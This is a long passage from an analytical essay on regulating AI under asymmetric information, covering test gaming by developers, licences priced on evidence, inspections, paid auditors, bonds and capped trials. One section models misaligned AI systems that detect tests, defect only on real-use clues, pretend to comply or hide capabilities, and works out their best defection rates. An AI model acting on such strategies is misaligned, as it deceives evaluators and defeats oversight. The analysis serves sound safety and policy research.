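The two boundaries are the most a developer can gain by gaming the test. If a pass earns restricted release and a failure earns nothing, gaming gains 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. If a pass earns full release, it gains 0.7 × 10 = 7. Between these boundaries, just enough developers game the test to keep the regulator's belief after a pass at 0.875, which leaves the regulator indifferent between full and restricted release.

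Within each range, raising the cost of gaming changes how the regulator acts but not its payoff. If the cost rises from 1 to 3, for instance because the regulator varies the questions a little, the regulator blocks more of the systems that fail. Developers therefore game just as often, and their average payoff falls from 4.56 to 3.67. Until the cost reaches about 5.1, developers as a group average less than they would with no test. A regulator that can make gaming only slightly harder therefore makes the test more burdensome without learning more from it.

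The sharp steps come from having only three possible terms and one kind of hazard. With finer gradations, the regulator's gains would probably be more gradual. The amount at stake would still matter, because a developer who wouldn't bother to game a test when passing is worth little may do so when passing opens a large market.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen knew what its diesel cars emitted, while regulators relied on a test that the cars' software could detect. The deception became public in 2015, after researchers measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

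Gaming the test presumably cost little per car, because every car could run the same program, while a pass gave access to whole markets. The case therefore falls in the lowest range of the table. But the regulators don't seem to have discounted the passes as they would in equilibrium, so the outcome was closer to the one for an unsuspecting regulator.

Kovařík and colleagues give several similar examples. Some smartphones run software that boosts their performance during common benchmarks. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them several months after a firmware update. HP had set this delay, which made it less likely that anyone would notice the change. No test before release, however realistic, could have caught this, because the printers still accepted the cartridges at the time.

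An AI developer might not need to program anything of the kind, because it can change the model it serves after the test. *Auditing a Moving Target*, a 2026 study of fairness audits, examined the terms of six model providers and found that no contract guarantees that a specific model will stay the same or that the provider will announce changes. Four of the six offer fixed versions, but they promise this in documentation that they can rewrite. OpenAI's documentation says that changes to its infrastructure, made a few times a year, can alter the output of the same model. Such changes may be innocent, but a regulator that sees only behaviour can't easily tell them from changes made in bad faith.

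### Making hazardous developers stay away

The developer in the release game pays nothing to apply. If applying were expensive, developers with hazardous systems might not apply. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) works out when this happens, using the example of drug companies that know whether their drugs are effective.

In their example, a trial costs $10 million, and the regulator approves 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects the $10 million trial to bring in only $5 million, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug is effective. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects a profit of $40 million and applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the regulator's error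 rates haven't changed.

The general rule is that a company with a bad product enters once

$$\text{false-approval rate} > \frac{\text{entry fee}}{\text{reward}}$$

The entry fee here includes the cost of the trial. A regulator that wants to keep bad products out must be stricter when the reward is larger. In the billion-dollar case, cutting the false-approval rate to 0.5% would make applying unprofitable again. But too strict a standard can also deter companies with good products, if their chance of approval falls below the ratio of the fee to the reward.

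Bates and colleagues apply the rule to simplified versions of American drug approval, with trials costing $50 million. If the regulator requires success in two trials, a company whose placebo would be worth $10 billion if approved expects to lose $44 million by applying. Under a looser version that requires success in only one of two trials, it expects to gain $444 million. For AI, the ratio of testing cost to the value of release could be very small. If testing costs the developer $1 million and release is worth $1 billion, a false-approval rate above one in a thousand makes applying worthwhile. The cost of building the system doesn't discourage an application, because the developer has already spent that money when it decides whether to apply.

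The entry fee can help the regulator a lot in the release game, but only in combination with a binding rule. Suppose the regulator commits to fully releasing a system that passes and blocking one that fails. A developer with a safe system expects 9 from applying. A developer with a hazardous system expects 2 without gaming and 8 with it, after subtracting the gaming cost of 1. A fee between 8 and 9 therefore keeps out all the hazardous systems, and the regulator averages 2.52, close to the 2.80 it would get with perfect information. If gaming were impossible, a fee between 2 and 8 would do the same.

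This solution has drawbacks. The fee takes most of what a safe system is worth to its developer, and the range of workable fees is only as wide as the gaming cost, so no fee would work if gaming were free. The regulator would also have to block the one in ten applicants that failed, even though it would know that every applicant had a safe system. If it let those through, developers with hazardous systems would start applying too.

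### Licences priced on evidence

A regulator can also vary the reward with the strength of the evidence. Bates and colleagues do this with *e-values*, measures of evidence that are never negative and average at most 1 when the product is bad. If a licence lets the developer earn the entry fee multiplied by an e-value, a developer with a bad product can't profit on average. For the ungamed public test, a suitable e-value is 5 after a pass and zero after a failure, since a hazardous system passes one time in five and 0.2 × 5 is 1. The regulator doesn't need a prior for this, whereas the earlier calculations all depended on the starting belief of 0.7. Bates and colleagues also prove that such licences protect a regulator best against the worst possible mix of applicants.

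Later work extends the idea in two directions. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), companies have private beliefs about whether their product works but aren't certain. The paper finds the regulator's best approval threshold when that threshold also affects who applies. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) lets evidence accumulate and allows the developer to stop at any time. Because a developer could then keep testing until it had a lucky run, the paper uses a running e-value that averages at most 1 for a bad product, whenever the developer stops. The chance that a bad product's e-value ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the regulator can safely promise a reward of 20 times the fee for reaching that level, provided it offers no other reward.

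Singh and colleagues apply this approach to AI, asking which requirements a regulator can enforce perfectly from behaviour alone. A provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets the most the provider may charge given the test evidence, up to a fixed cap. Enforcement is perfect when every provider that meets the requirement expects a profit from at least one licence, and no provider that breaks it expects to recover the fee from any licence.

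Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists exactly when the *non-compliant evidence distributions* form a closed, convex set. An evidence distribution describes how often a system produces each possible test outcome. A set of them is convex if any random mixture of two members is also a member, and closed if it includes its boundary.

Convexity is necessary because a licence's expected value is an average over outcomes. Let *P* and *Q* be the distributions of two non-compliant systems, π a licence and *C* the fee. If neither system recovers the fee, then a mixture that uses the first with probability λ doesn't either:

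$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\pi] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\pi] \le C$$

Any menu that excludes both systems also excludes every mixture of them, even if the mixture meets the requirement. Conversely, if the set of distributions that break the requirement is closed and convex, a flat boundary separates it from each compliant distribution, and the regulator can turn that boundary into a licence.

Checklists of several requirements usually fail the condition. Suppose a rule demands at least 80% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95% for the first group and 70% for the second, and another model scores the reverse. Each fails one requirement, but a provider that sends every request to one of the two at random scores 82.5% for both groups and meets both requirements. If the regulator grants a profitable licence on that evidence, at least one of the original models can profit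 from the same licence. If it refuses, it also rejects an honest provider whose single model scores 82.5% for both groups, because the evidence is the same.

The regulator can avoid this problem by also banning every mixture of non-compliant systems, but that excludes some compliant ones. Or it can replace the checklist with a requirement on an average, which satisfies the theorem's conditions. But a rule that average accuracy must be at least 80% would allow both of the lopsided models, which the checklist was meant to exclude.

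In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, models had to tell water birds from land birds in photographs where the background usually revealed the answer. A model that relied on the background couldn't earn back its fee of 15, while one trained to rely on it less earned the maximum of 250. In a fairness simulation, the regulator allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups, but the available licences were set so cautiously that providers entered only if their gap was about 0.45 or less. Providers with gaps between that level and 0.6 stayed out, even though they complied with the limit.

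None of these licences would have stopped Volkswagen, which rigged its emissions tests. Bates and colleagues state that their model contains no hidden action that affects the outcome, and Singh and colleagues treat the evidence a system produces as its type. If cheating raises a hazardous system's pass rate from 0.2 to 0.9, the e-value of 5 after a pass averages 4.5 instead of 1, and entry becomes very profitable. The models work much better for developers that choose whether to take an honest test than for those that corrupt it.

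### When the AI system is the informed player

When an AI system itself recognises a test and adapts to it, the developer may know no more than the regulator, and the system becomes the informed player. The analysis applies even if the system has no desires and understands nothing. As Kovařík and colleagues point out, the system only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, which the software in the Volkswagen cars did.

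The paper returns to the AI coding assistant from its naïve argument, in which a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on a fixed 1% of tasks. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if none of them turns up insecure code. Customers then use it 10,000 times. This time, a misaligned assistant chooses the fraction of tasks, *p*, on which it writes insecure code. It gains 1 each time it does so in real use, and nothing otherwise.

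Suppose first that it can't tell tests from real use and remembers nothing from one task to the next. It must then use the same *p* throughout, and chooses it to maximise the chance of passing all the tests multiplied by the gain from release:

$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p$$

The assistant's best choice is *p* = 1/1001, or about one fault in 1,000 tasks. It then gets through the tests undetected with probability 0.37 and goes on to cause about 10 faults. A run of 1,000 clean tests lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to about 27%. Under the naïve argument, the same results lowered it to less than 1 in 20,000.

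More tests of this kind barely raise the chance of detecting the misaligned assistant. With 10,000 tests, it would defect about once in 10,000 tasks and would still pass with probability 0.37. The extra testing would improve its behaviour after release, though, because it would cause about one fault instead of 10.

If a misaligned assistant can always tell a test from real use, it complies in every test and defects every time afterwards. A clean record then leaves the company's estimate of misalignment at 50%, no matter how many tests the company runs. If the assistant writes secure code in a test, the company learns that it is able to, but not whether it will do so in real use.

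Partial recognition can be nearly as bad. Kovařík and colleagues consider a system that sometimes sees a clue that could appear only in real use. Suppose the clue appears in 1% of uses, and nothing reveals that a test is a test. A misaligned assistant's best strategy is then to behave perfectly unless it sees the clue. It is certain to pass all 1,000 tests and then causes about 100 faults, ten times as many as when it could recognise nothing. With these payoffs, this strategy is best whenever clues appear in more than about one use in 1,000. Extra tests make the strategy more attractive, because they make defecting without a clue riskier.

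The opposite happens if tests often contain clues that they are tests and real use rarely contains clues that it is real. The absence of clues then suggests to the system that a task is real, so it may defect. Some of those tasks will be tests, and the evaluator can catch the system defecting. The value of additional tests therefore depends on which kind of clue is more common.

An evaluator must also recognise harm when it sees it. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, *pretend*, which serves the misaligned system's aims somewhat but looks the same as compliance. A misaligned system then never truly complies, because pretending is just as safe and serves its aims better. Subtle flaws that look like honest mistakes would give a system this advantage.

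Evaluators can try to measure how well a system tells tests from real use. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute collected records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Researchers ask a model to distinguish such records from test transcripts, and separately check whether it raises the possibility of a test unprompted. A regulator with only behavioural access would have trouble building such a comparison for other uses, because it doesn't see what customers do with the system.

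Even a measured difference in behaviour has two possible explanations. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a system that has merely overfitted to features of the tests from one that adapts its behaviour to serve different objectives in different settings. The two cannot be told apart by their behaviour within the tests.

### Screening or disciplining

In the coding example, tests both catch some misaligned systems and restrain the rest. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call these effects *screening* and *disciplining* and work out which one an evaluator should aim for. In their model, the AI system performs one real task after its release. The evaluator gains *G* if the system takes the good action and loses 1 if it takes the bad one. An aligned system has the same payoffs as the evaluator, while a misaligned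 one gains *R* from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If the system is not released, everyone gets zero. A misaligned system would therefore rather not be released than be released and behave well, which Chen and colleagues intend as a worst case.

The evaluator can run any number of tests that look exactly like the real task, and the system has no memory of earlier ones. It therefore takes the good action with the same probability, γ, every time. A misaligned system will accept release only if γ is no higher than *R*/(*R* + 1), since otherwise it expects a loss. The evaluator wants to release a system that it knows to be misaligned only if γ is at least 1/(*G* + 1). Both can gain only if

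$$\frac{R}{R+1} > \frac{1}{G+1}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad R > \frac{1}{G}$$

Screening is best when *R* is at or below 1/*G*, because the evaluator can do no better than keep misaligned systems out. Above that threshold, disciplining is best, because release is worth so much to a misaligned system that it will behave well enough to be useful.

The release game without the restricted option fits this model if full release leads to a single action, worth 4 to the regulator if it is good and −16 if it is bad. Then *G* is 4/16, or 0.25, and the dividing line is *R* = 4. A misaligned system must behave well at least 80% of the time to be worth releasing.

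Suppose *R* is 1, so screening is best. The regulator releases the system only if it takes the good action in every test. With *N* tests, a misaligned system's best reply is

$$\gamma = \frac{N}{N+1} \times \frac{R}{R+1}$$

The system passes a single test 25% of the time and all of five tests about 1.3% of the time. With enough tests, the regulator's average approaches 2.80, the same as with perfect information. The coding assistant kept its 37% chance because it had no preference against behaving well after release. This system does have that preference, so it doesn't behave well often enough to pass a long series of tests.

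Now suppose *R* is 9. A misaligned system will accept release even if it has to behave well 90% of the time. The regulator can announce that it will run a great many tests and release any system that takes the good action in slightly less than 90% of them. A misaligned system then behaves well just often enough to qualify, and both types almost always get released. In the limit the regulator averages

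$$0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times (0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 16) = 3.40$$

This is more than it would get from knowing every system's type, because it also benefits from the misaligned systems. The result depends on the regulator being willing to accept one bad action in ten from a misaligned system. That may be reasonable for faulty code that someone can repair, but it would be a poor policy for anything catastrophic.

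### What fails without commitment

Disciplining at this level works only if the regulator can commit to its rule in advance. A misaligned system that behaves well 90% of the time is worth releasing whatever the tests show, so a regulator free to change its mind would release it even after a bad result. The system would anticipate this and have no reason to behave well. Without commitment, a misaligned system behaves well 80% of the time in equilibrium, the rate at which releasing it is worth zero to the regulator. The regulator's average payoff falls from 3.40 to 2.80. It needs only eight tests to reach that payoff, and more tests wouldn't raise it.

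Screening still works because it doesn't require the regulator to make a decision it would later regret. If *R* is 1 and a test reveals a bad action, the regulator wants to block the system anyway. If the system passes enough tests, its clean record is strong enough evidence to justify release.

The outcome is much worse if the system remembers earlier tests. The regulator can still keep it unsure whether it is being tested by randomising the number of tests. For example, it could choose any number from 0 to 99 with equal probability and release the system if it behaves well in every test. A misaligned system does best to misbehave at its first opportunity, and the regulator catches it 99 times in 100. But this plan requires the regulator to release one system in 100 untested. In the release game an untested full release is worth −2, so a regulator that wasn't bound by its plan would run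 a test instead.

Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, tests are useless to the evaluator in this setting. Suppose the number of tests has an upper limit. After the last possible test, a misaligned system knows that the next task is real and will certainly take the bad action. The evaluator will release a system at that point only if its clean record has made misalignment less likely. The record doesn't make it less likely, because misaligned systems that have waited this long have the same clean record as aligned ones. In the release game without the restricted option, the regulator would block everything and get a payoff of zero.

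Erasing memory therefore partly makes up for the lack of commitment, and it is easier to do with software than with people. An evaluator can run many copies of an AI system from the same starting state, and no copy knows what the others did. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), an early study of how such systems would choose, includes simulated testing among its benchmark problems and finds that even a misaligned agent does best to behave well most of the time, if not always.

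Making the tests look real is harder. Chen and colleagues show that screening still works if the system picks up clues about where it is, as long as every clue it might see in real use also sometimes appears in tests. This condition fails for the coding assistant that waited for a clue found only in real use. The method also needs tasks that an evaluator can simulate without causing harm and can grade. Checking a mathematical proof qualifies, but running a business for a year probably doesn't. *Friend or Foe* (2025) takes the different approach of limiting how much harm a misaligned AI adviser can do, rather than trying to detect one.

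An AI system caught hiding its capabilities may still be aligned. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models AI systems that can hide how capable they are from evaluators who would halt a highly capable one. In the model, capability and alignment are independent, and highly capable systems are not too common. If a system's expected gain from continuing, allowing for the chance of detection, exceeds what it loses by hiding, then in every equilibrium without randomisation all highly capable systems hide, including the aligned ones. Because both aligned and misaligned systems hide, the evaluator can't infer alignment from concealment. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt AI shouldn't depend on capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable system a reason to underperform.

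## How inspections and menus of terms change the developer's choice

Gaming a test usually leaves evidence. A developer that trains its system to behave well on the regulator's questions needs training examples that resemble those questions, which leaves traces in its data, its logs and its employees' memories. To look for these traces, a regulator needs access to the developer's records, not just to the system's behaviour. That access may be valuable even if the regulator seldom uses it, because the developer has to decide whether to game the test before it knows whether anyone will check.

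### What it takes to deter gaming

In the earlier public test, a hazardous system passes with probability 0.2, or 0.9 if its developer pays 1 to game it. The regulator now also inspects each applicant's records with probability *i*. An inspection always detects gaming if it occurred, and the regulator then blocks the system and fines the developer *F*. If it finds no gaming, the regulator allows full release of a system that passes and blocks one that fails.

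A developer with a hazardous system expects 2 from taking the test honestly. If it games the test, it expects

$$9(1-i) - 1 - iF$$

Honesty is at least as good when

$$i \ge \frac{6}{9+F}$$

To stop developers from gaming the test, the regulator has to inspect two thirds of applicants if there is no fine, or one fifth if the fine is 21. The test is then worth 1.56 to the regulator, as it was when developers couldn't game it. If each inspection costs 1, the regulator nets 0.89 without the fine and 1.36 with it, compared with 0.80 in the gaming equilibrium without inspections.

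When the programme works perfectly, these inspections find no violations, so anyone who judged it by the number of violations found would call it a waste of money.

Real inspections can miss gaming. If an inspection detects it with probability *d*, the inspection rate needed to deter it rises to 6/(*d*(9 + *F*)). At *d* = 0.5 and without a fine, even inspecting every applicant wouldn't deter gaming, but with a fine of 21, inspecting 40% of them would be enough. An inspector with the training records might do better than the examiners in the sandbagging experiment, who lacked those records and missed half the sandbaggers.

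Large fines also make false accusations expensive. Suppose one in ten inspections of an honest developer wrongly finds gaming. With a fine of 21, the required inspection rate rises slightly, to about 22%, and a developer with a safe system loses 0.65 on average. Since nobody games the test at that inspection rate, every accusation is false, but the regulator must still punish the accused to deter gaming.

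### Why the regulator may not bother

Once developers stop gaming the test, an inspection costs 1 and finds nothing, so a regulator that decided case by case would stop inspecting. Developers would expect this and start gaming the test again. Economists call this an inspection game. Either the regulator commits to an inspection rate in advance or both sides end up randomising.

Suppose the regulator sees the test result before deciding whether to inspect a system that passed. In equilibrium, about 23% of developers with hazardous systems game the test. At that rate, the regulator does equally well by inspecting a system that passed or by restricting it without an inspection. Without a fine, the regulator inspects 45% of the systems that pass, which leaves developers with hazardous systems indifferent between gaming the test and being honest. With a fine of 21, it inspects only 10%.

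The larger fine doesn't reduce gaming, because the regulator responds to it by inspecting less. The regulator nets 1.04 in either case (assuming it doesn't keep the fines; keeping them would give it another reason to inspect). Developers with safe systems benefit from inspections, because a pass without one earns them only restricted release. Under the larger fine, fewer of them get full release, and their average payoff falls from 6.55 to 4.96.

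A regulator that can commit to an inspection policy can spend less on deterrence when the fine is larger. It can also save money by inspecting only systems that pass the test, because developers have no reason to game a test in order to fail it.

| Inspections | Regulator's net payoff, no fine | Regulator's net payoff, fine of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Decided after each pass, no commitment | 1.04 | 1.04 |
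| Random share of all applicants, committed | 0.89 | 1.36 |
| Random share of passes, committed | 1.10 | 1.41 |

Committing to a wasteful rule can be worse than not committing at all, as the column without a fine shows. A legislature could provide the commitment by funding a fixed number of inspections each year and having someone draw the names in public. An agency that has to justify each inspection individually would have trouble keeping up that rate.

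### Checking only some reports

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, developed a theory of when to check a claim if checking costs money. One person has an uncertain income that only he will see, and another agrees to share the risk. They decide in advance what the first person will pay and when his income will be checked. A check always reveals his true income.

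When nobody checks the payer's income, the payment must be a fixed amount, because if it depended on his income he would always report whichever income led to the smallest payment. When someone does check, the payer must owe less than that fixed amount, even after adding the cost of the check, or he wouldn't ask for one. Under the best contract of this kind, he pays the fixed amount when his income is high and submits to a check when it is low. Townsend points out that ordinary debt has the same form, because a firm makes a fixed payment unless it declares bankruptcy, and outsiders go through its books only if it does.

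Townsend then shows that checking at random can be better than checking every time. If every claim of low income leads to a check, lying is strictly worse than honesty for someone whose income is high. The parties can therefore check slightly less often, and save part of the cost, without making a lie worthwhile. If penalties can be severe enough, the parties can bring the probability of a check as close to zero as they like, but not to zero itself, because then nothing would deter a lie. The formula 6/(9 + *F*) also approaches zero without reaching it as the fine grows.

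In Townsend's model, the parties sign a contract before either knows the income, and it commits both of them to its terms, including the probability of a check. A developer that already knows its system is hazardous would not sign such a contract, so for AI the law would have to impose it.

The regulator can also wait until something goes wrong before checking compliance. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) distinguish the stage that a rule governs from the stage at which someone checks compliance. A rule can therefore apply to the trained model before its release even if the regulator examines compliance only later. They generally see the most promise in rules about the trained model, because restrictions on training have to be written before anyone knows what the model will be like, and penalties for bad outcomes partly punish bad luck. But examining a complex model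 before release may cost more than a regulator with few resources can afford.

Suppose, in the release game, that a hazardous system on full release causes visible harm with probability 0.5, and that the regulator inspects the developer's records only after such harm. A developer that games the test then faces an inspection with probability 0.45, and a fine of about 13.3 is enough to deter it. Only 3 in 100 applications lead to an inspection, all from honest developers whose hazardous systems passed by luck, so the regulator nets 1.53, more than it gets from any arrangement in the table. But this works only if someone can trace the harm to the system, the records survive, and the developer can pay. After a catastrophe, the threat of an inspection would come too late to help.

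### Who pays the inspector

An inspection deters gaming only if the inspector reports what it finds. The best field evidence on this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where since 1996 heavily polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed that arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and followed them for two years.

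Each plant in the treatment group had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of an average audit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the plants, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these checks but not which readings would be repeated. In the second year, their pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

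Plants in the control group paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples. Many auditors apparently didn't take complete measurements. The researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of these plants and found that 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than either a violation or an implausibly low reading.

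In the treatment group, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The result holds when the same auditor's work in the two groups is compared, so it wasn't because the scheme attracted more honest auditors. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants were most at risk of the regulator's harshest penalties, which it kept for large violations.

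AI developers often choose and pay their outside evaluators, so the conflict of interest that corrupted the control group's reports exists there too. Other parts of the experiment are harder to carry over:

- A second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same instrument. Two teams that audit an AI system may disagree because their methods differ, and it's hard to pay for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer.
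- Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year and hundreds of plants. With a handful of frontier developers and few qualified evaluators, random assignment would leave little to chance.
- The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it did punish violations often. An honest report to a regulator without such powers might change nothing.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. The combination probably matters because the changes support each other. Without the repeat measurements, for instance, a plant could still have bribed an auditor it hadn't chosen. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund without checking their work would be a much weaker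 reform than the one in Gujarat.

Plants in the experiment could still game the audits by running their filters on the day of a visit and switching them off afterwards, because auditors arranged their visits in advance.

### When the regulator can read only a summary

Even an honest inspector may be unable to understand a large model. A regulator could respond by allowing only models simple enough for it to understand completely. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) examine the downsides of this restriction, using the example of a lender that builds a credit-scoring model and a regulator that can process only a short summary of it.

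In this theory, the summary shows how the model's predictions vary with a few chosen variables. The regulator can restrict what the summary can show, but the lender can then do as it likes with everything the summary leaves out. The regulator can instead require a simple model that uses only a few variables, which gives it full control but loses whatever the other variables could have contributed.

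Let $f_L$ be the predictions the lender prefers, $f_R$ the ones the regulator prefers, and $x'\beta$ a summary in terms of the chosen variables. If the two sides want different predictions for the same people, the regulator does better by allowing a complex model and restricting its summary when

$$\min_\beta \mathbb{E}\big[(f_L - f_R - x'\beta)^2\big] < \min_\beta \mathbb{E}\big[(f_R - x'\beta)^2\big]$$

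The left side measures how much of the disagreement the summary misses, and the right side measures how much of the regulator's ideal model is lost if the model has to be simple. A ban on complex models therefore makes sense only if the disagreement is harder to summarise than the ideal model, for instance because the regulator and the developer want very different things.

Requiring a simpler model can even create a conflict. In another of their examples, a hospital and a software vendor agree on how likely each patient is to have a disease, but care about different groups of patients. A flexible enough model gives both of them the right answer for every patient. If a rule forces the vendor to leave out a variable, the vendor has to balance accuracy for some patients against accuracy for others, and it will favour the group it cares about.

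Blattner and colleagues also prove that the best summary of a model for a regulator covers the variables that best describe the disagreement between the regulator and the developer. Most explanation tools are instead designed to capture as much of a model's average behaviour as possible, which generally produces the wrong summary. Suppose a company worries that a manager's hiring model disadvantages women. A summary of how the model treats university degrees might explain most of the scores, yet leave the manager free to penalise gaps in a CV. If men and women differ in those gaps rather than in their degrees, the company should ask about the gaps.

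The test used about 300,000 American credit files with 518 variables each. The regulator wanted smaller differences between racial and ethnic groups. Each summary covered five variables. The gap below is the difference in approval rates between majority and minority applicants.

| Lender's model | Approval gap, percentage points | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.5 | 0.093 |
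| Simple, five variables | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Complex, restricted by a general summary | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, restricted by a targeted summary | About 0 | 0.103 |

Both restricted complex models predicted repayment better than the simple one and had a smaller gap, so the lender and the regulator should both prefer them.

In the release game, an inspector with limited time should look where the developer's interests diverge from the regulator's. Searching the training data for copies of the regulator's test questions would reveal more than a general overview of how the model works. But the method is demanding for the regulator. To set the restrictions in the credit example, the researchers trained the regulator's own ideal model on the same data and copied its figures for the five variables. A regulator of frontier AI can't build its own ideal version of the system. It also may not know what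 to ask about, and a hidden dangerous ability may not show up in any short summary.

### Letting the developer choose its terms

A regulator can sometimes learn what a developer knows without any access, by offering a choice of terms. The classic treatment is Baron and Myerson's *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982). In it, a regulator sets a monopoly's price and subsidy but can't see the firm's costs and has to rely on its report. Under the best policy, the price and subsidy depend on the report in a way that gives the firm no reason to lie. This amounts to offering the firm a menu of prices and subsidies and inferring its costs from its choice.

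In the release game, suppose the developer may choose between restricted release and full release with a bond of 12, a deposit it forfeits if the system causes harm. As before, a hazardous system on full release causes harm with probability 0.5, while a safe one never does. There is no test or inspection.

A developer that knows its system is safe chooses full release, which gives it 10 at no risk. A developer that knows its system is hazardous chooses restricted release, which gives it 5, because it expects only 10 − 6 = 4 from full release. On average, the developer gets 8.50 and the regulator gets 2.20, up from the 0.80 the regulator got with the gameable test and no inspections. With perfect information, the regulator would get 2.80. It gets less here only because it must allow hazardous systems restricted release to get their developers to identify themselves.

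The regulator has to grant restricted release when a developer requests it, even though the request reveals that the system is hazardous and the regulator would then rather block it. If developers expected to be blocked, those with hazardous systems would choose full release and risk the bond, because they would expect to gain 4 instead of nothing. A bond above 20 would prevent this by making full release unprofitable for them. The regulator could then drop the restricted option and get its 2.80. But 20 is twice what full release is worth, and a young company might not be able to raise it.

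Without the bond, the menu doesn't work, because every developer would choose full release. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, study Baron and Myerson's problem when the regulator can neither pay the firm nor charge it. They find conditions under which the best policy is a price cap. Similarly, a regulator that can't take deposits may have to set the same limit on release for every developer.

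### When the developer doesn't know either

The menu works because the developer acts on what it knows. A developer as uncertain as the regulator puts its chance of losing the bond at 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Full release is then worth 10 − 1.80 = 8.20 to the developer, so it chooses full release. The regulator gets −2 on average before counting forfeited bonds and −0.20 after, whereas restricting every system would have given it 0.80.

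| Size of bond | Choice if the developer knows the system is hazardous | Regulator's average if developers know | Choice if the developer doesn't know | Regulator's average if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Full | −2.00 | Full | −2.00 |
| 10 to 33.3 | Restricted | 2.20 | Full | −2.00 |
| Above 33.3 | Restricted | 2.20 | Restricted | 0.80 |

These figures leave out the money from forfeited bonds. With a bond of 12, a regulator that can't tell informed developers from uninformed ones should offer the menu only if more than two thirds of all developers know their system's type. The threshold falls to about 42% if the regulator counts forfeited bonds as full compensation for harm. Counting them this way may be reasonable for fraud losses but hardly for deaths.

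A bond above 33.3 seems safe whatever developers know, but this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a safe system never forfeits the bond. If people wrongly blamed safe systems for harm 15% of the time, a bond of 34 would make a developer with a safe system give up on full release. A developer can therefore lose a bond through bad luck, whereas inspectors at least look at what the developer did.

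A bond also gives an uninformed developer a reason to learn its system's type. With a bond of 12, learning the type before choosing raises the developer's average payoff from 8.20 to 8.50, so it would pay up to 0.30 for a conclusive private test. With a bond of 30, it would pay up to 3. Once it has tested, it chooses like an informed developer and the regulator gets 2.20. A large bond can therefore be worth having even when developers start out uninformed, as long as good tests exist. If nobody knows how to measure the risk, the bond can only discourage developers or take their money.

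### When they disagree about the risk

So far both sides have started from the same belief. Suppose instead that an uninformed developer puts the probability of safety at 0.95 while the regulator puts it at 0.7. The developer thinks it has only a 2.5% chance of losing the bond, so it would choose restricted release only if the bond exceeded 200. If it were certain its system was safe, no bond would be large enough to make it choose restricted release.

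Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In the first period, a developer can sell its algorithm to some or all of the population. Up to a point, having more users makes it more likely that everyone learns something about the harm. In the second period, the developer or the regulator can expand the release or withdraw the algorithm. The developer is at least as optimistic about harm as society is, and only the developer knows how optimistic it is.

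If everyone held the same beliefs, a tax equal to the harm done would be enough, because the developer would expect to pay the full cost of its decision. An optimistic developer expects less harm, and therefore a lower tax, so it releases too much. The regulator could instead charge in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm, with a correction for the developer's optimism. But more optimistic developers would owe more, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

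A tax still works in the second period, when the best choice is either full release or none, because the regulator can set it to zero or take all the revenue. In the first period, the best choice may be a trial of limited size, but the same tax rate leads to trials of different sizes depending on developers' beliefs, which the regulator can't see. A cap on the number of users avoids this problem because developers in the model always want to sell at least as many licences as the cap allows. The regulator therefore gets the trial it wants without knowing their beliefs. After the trial, it approves the algorithm or orders its withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy achieves the best possible outcome in their model, and that it still works when developers can't pay for damage beyond their revenue.

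The release game gives a rough estimate of how much the regulator gains by requiring a restricted release first. Suppose that two periods count equally and that any release in the first reveals the system's type to everyone. The regulator's payoff averages (0.80 + 2.80)/2 = 1.80 if it requires restricted release first and then decides, and 0.40 if it lets the developer start with full release. The developer would average 8.50 by starting with full release and 6 by starting with restricted release, so the regulator has to make the restricted first release compulsory.

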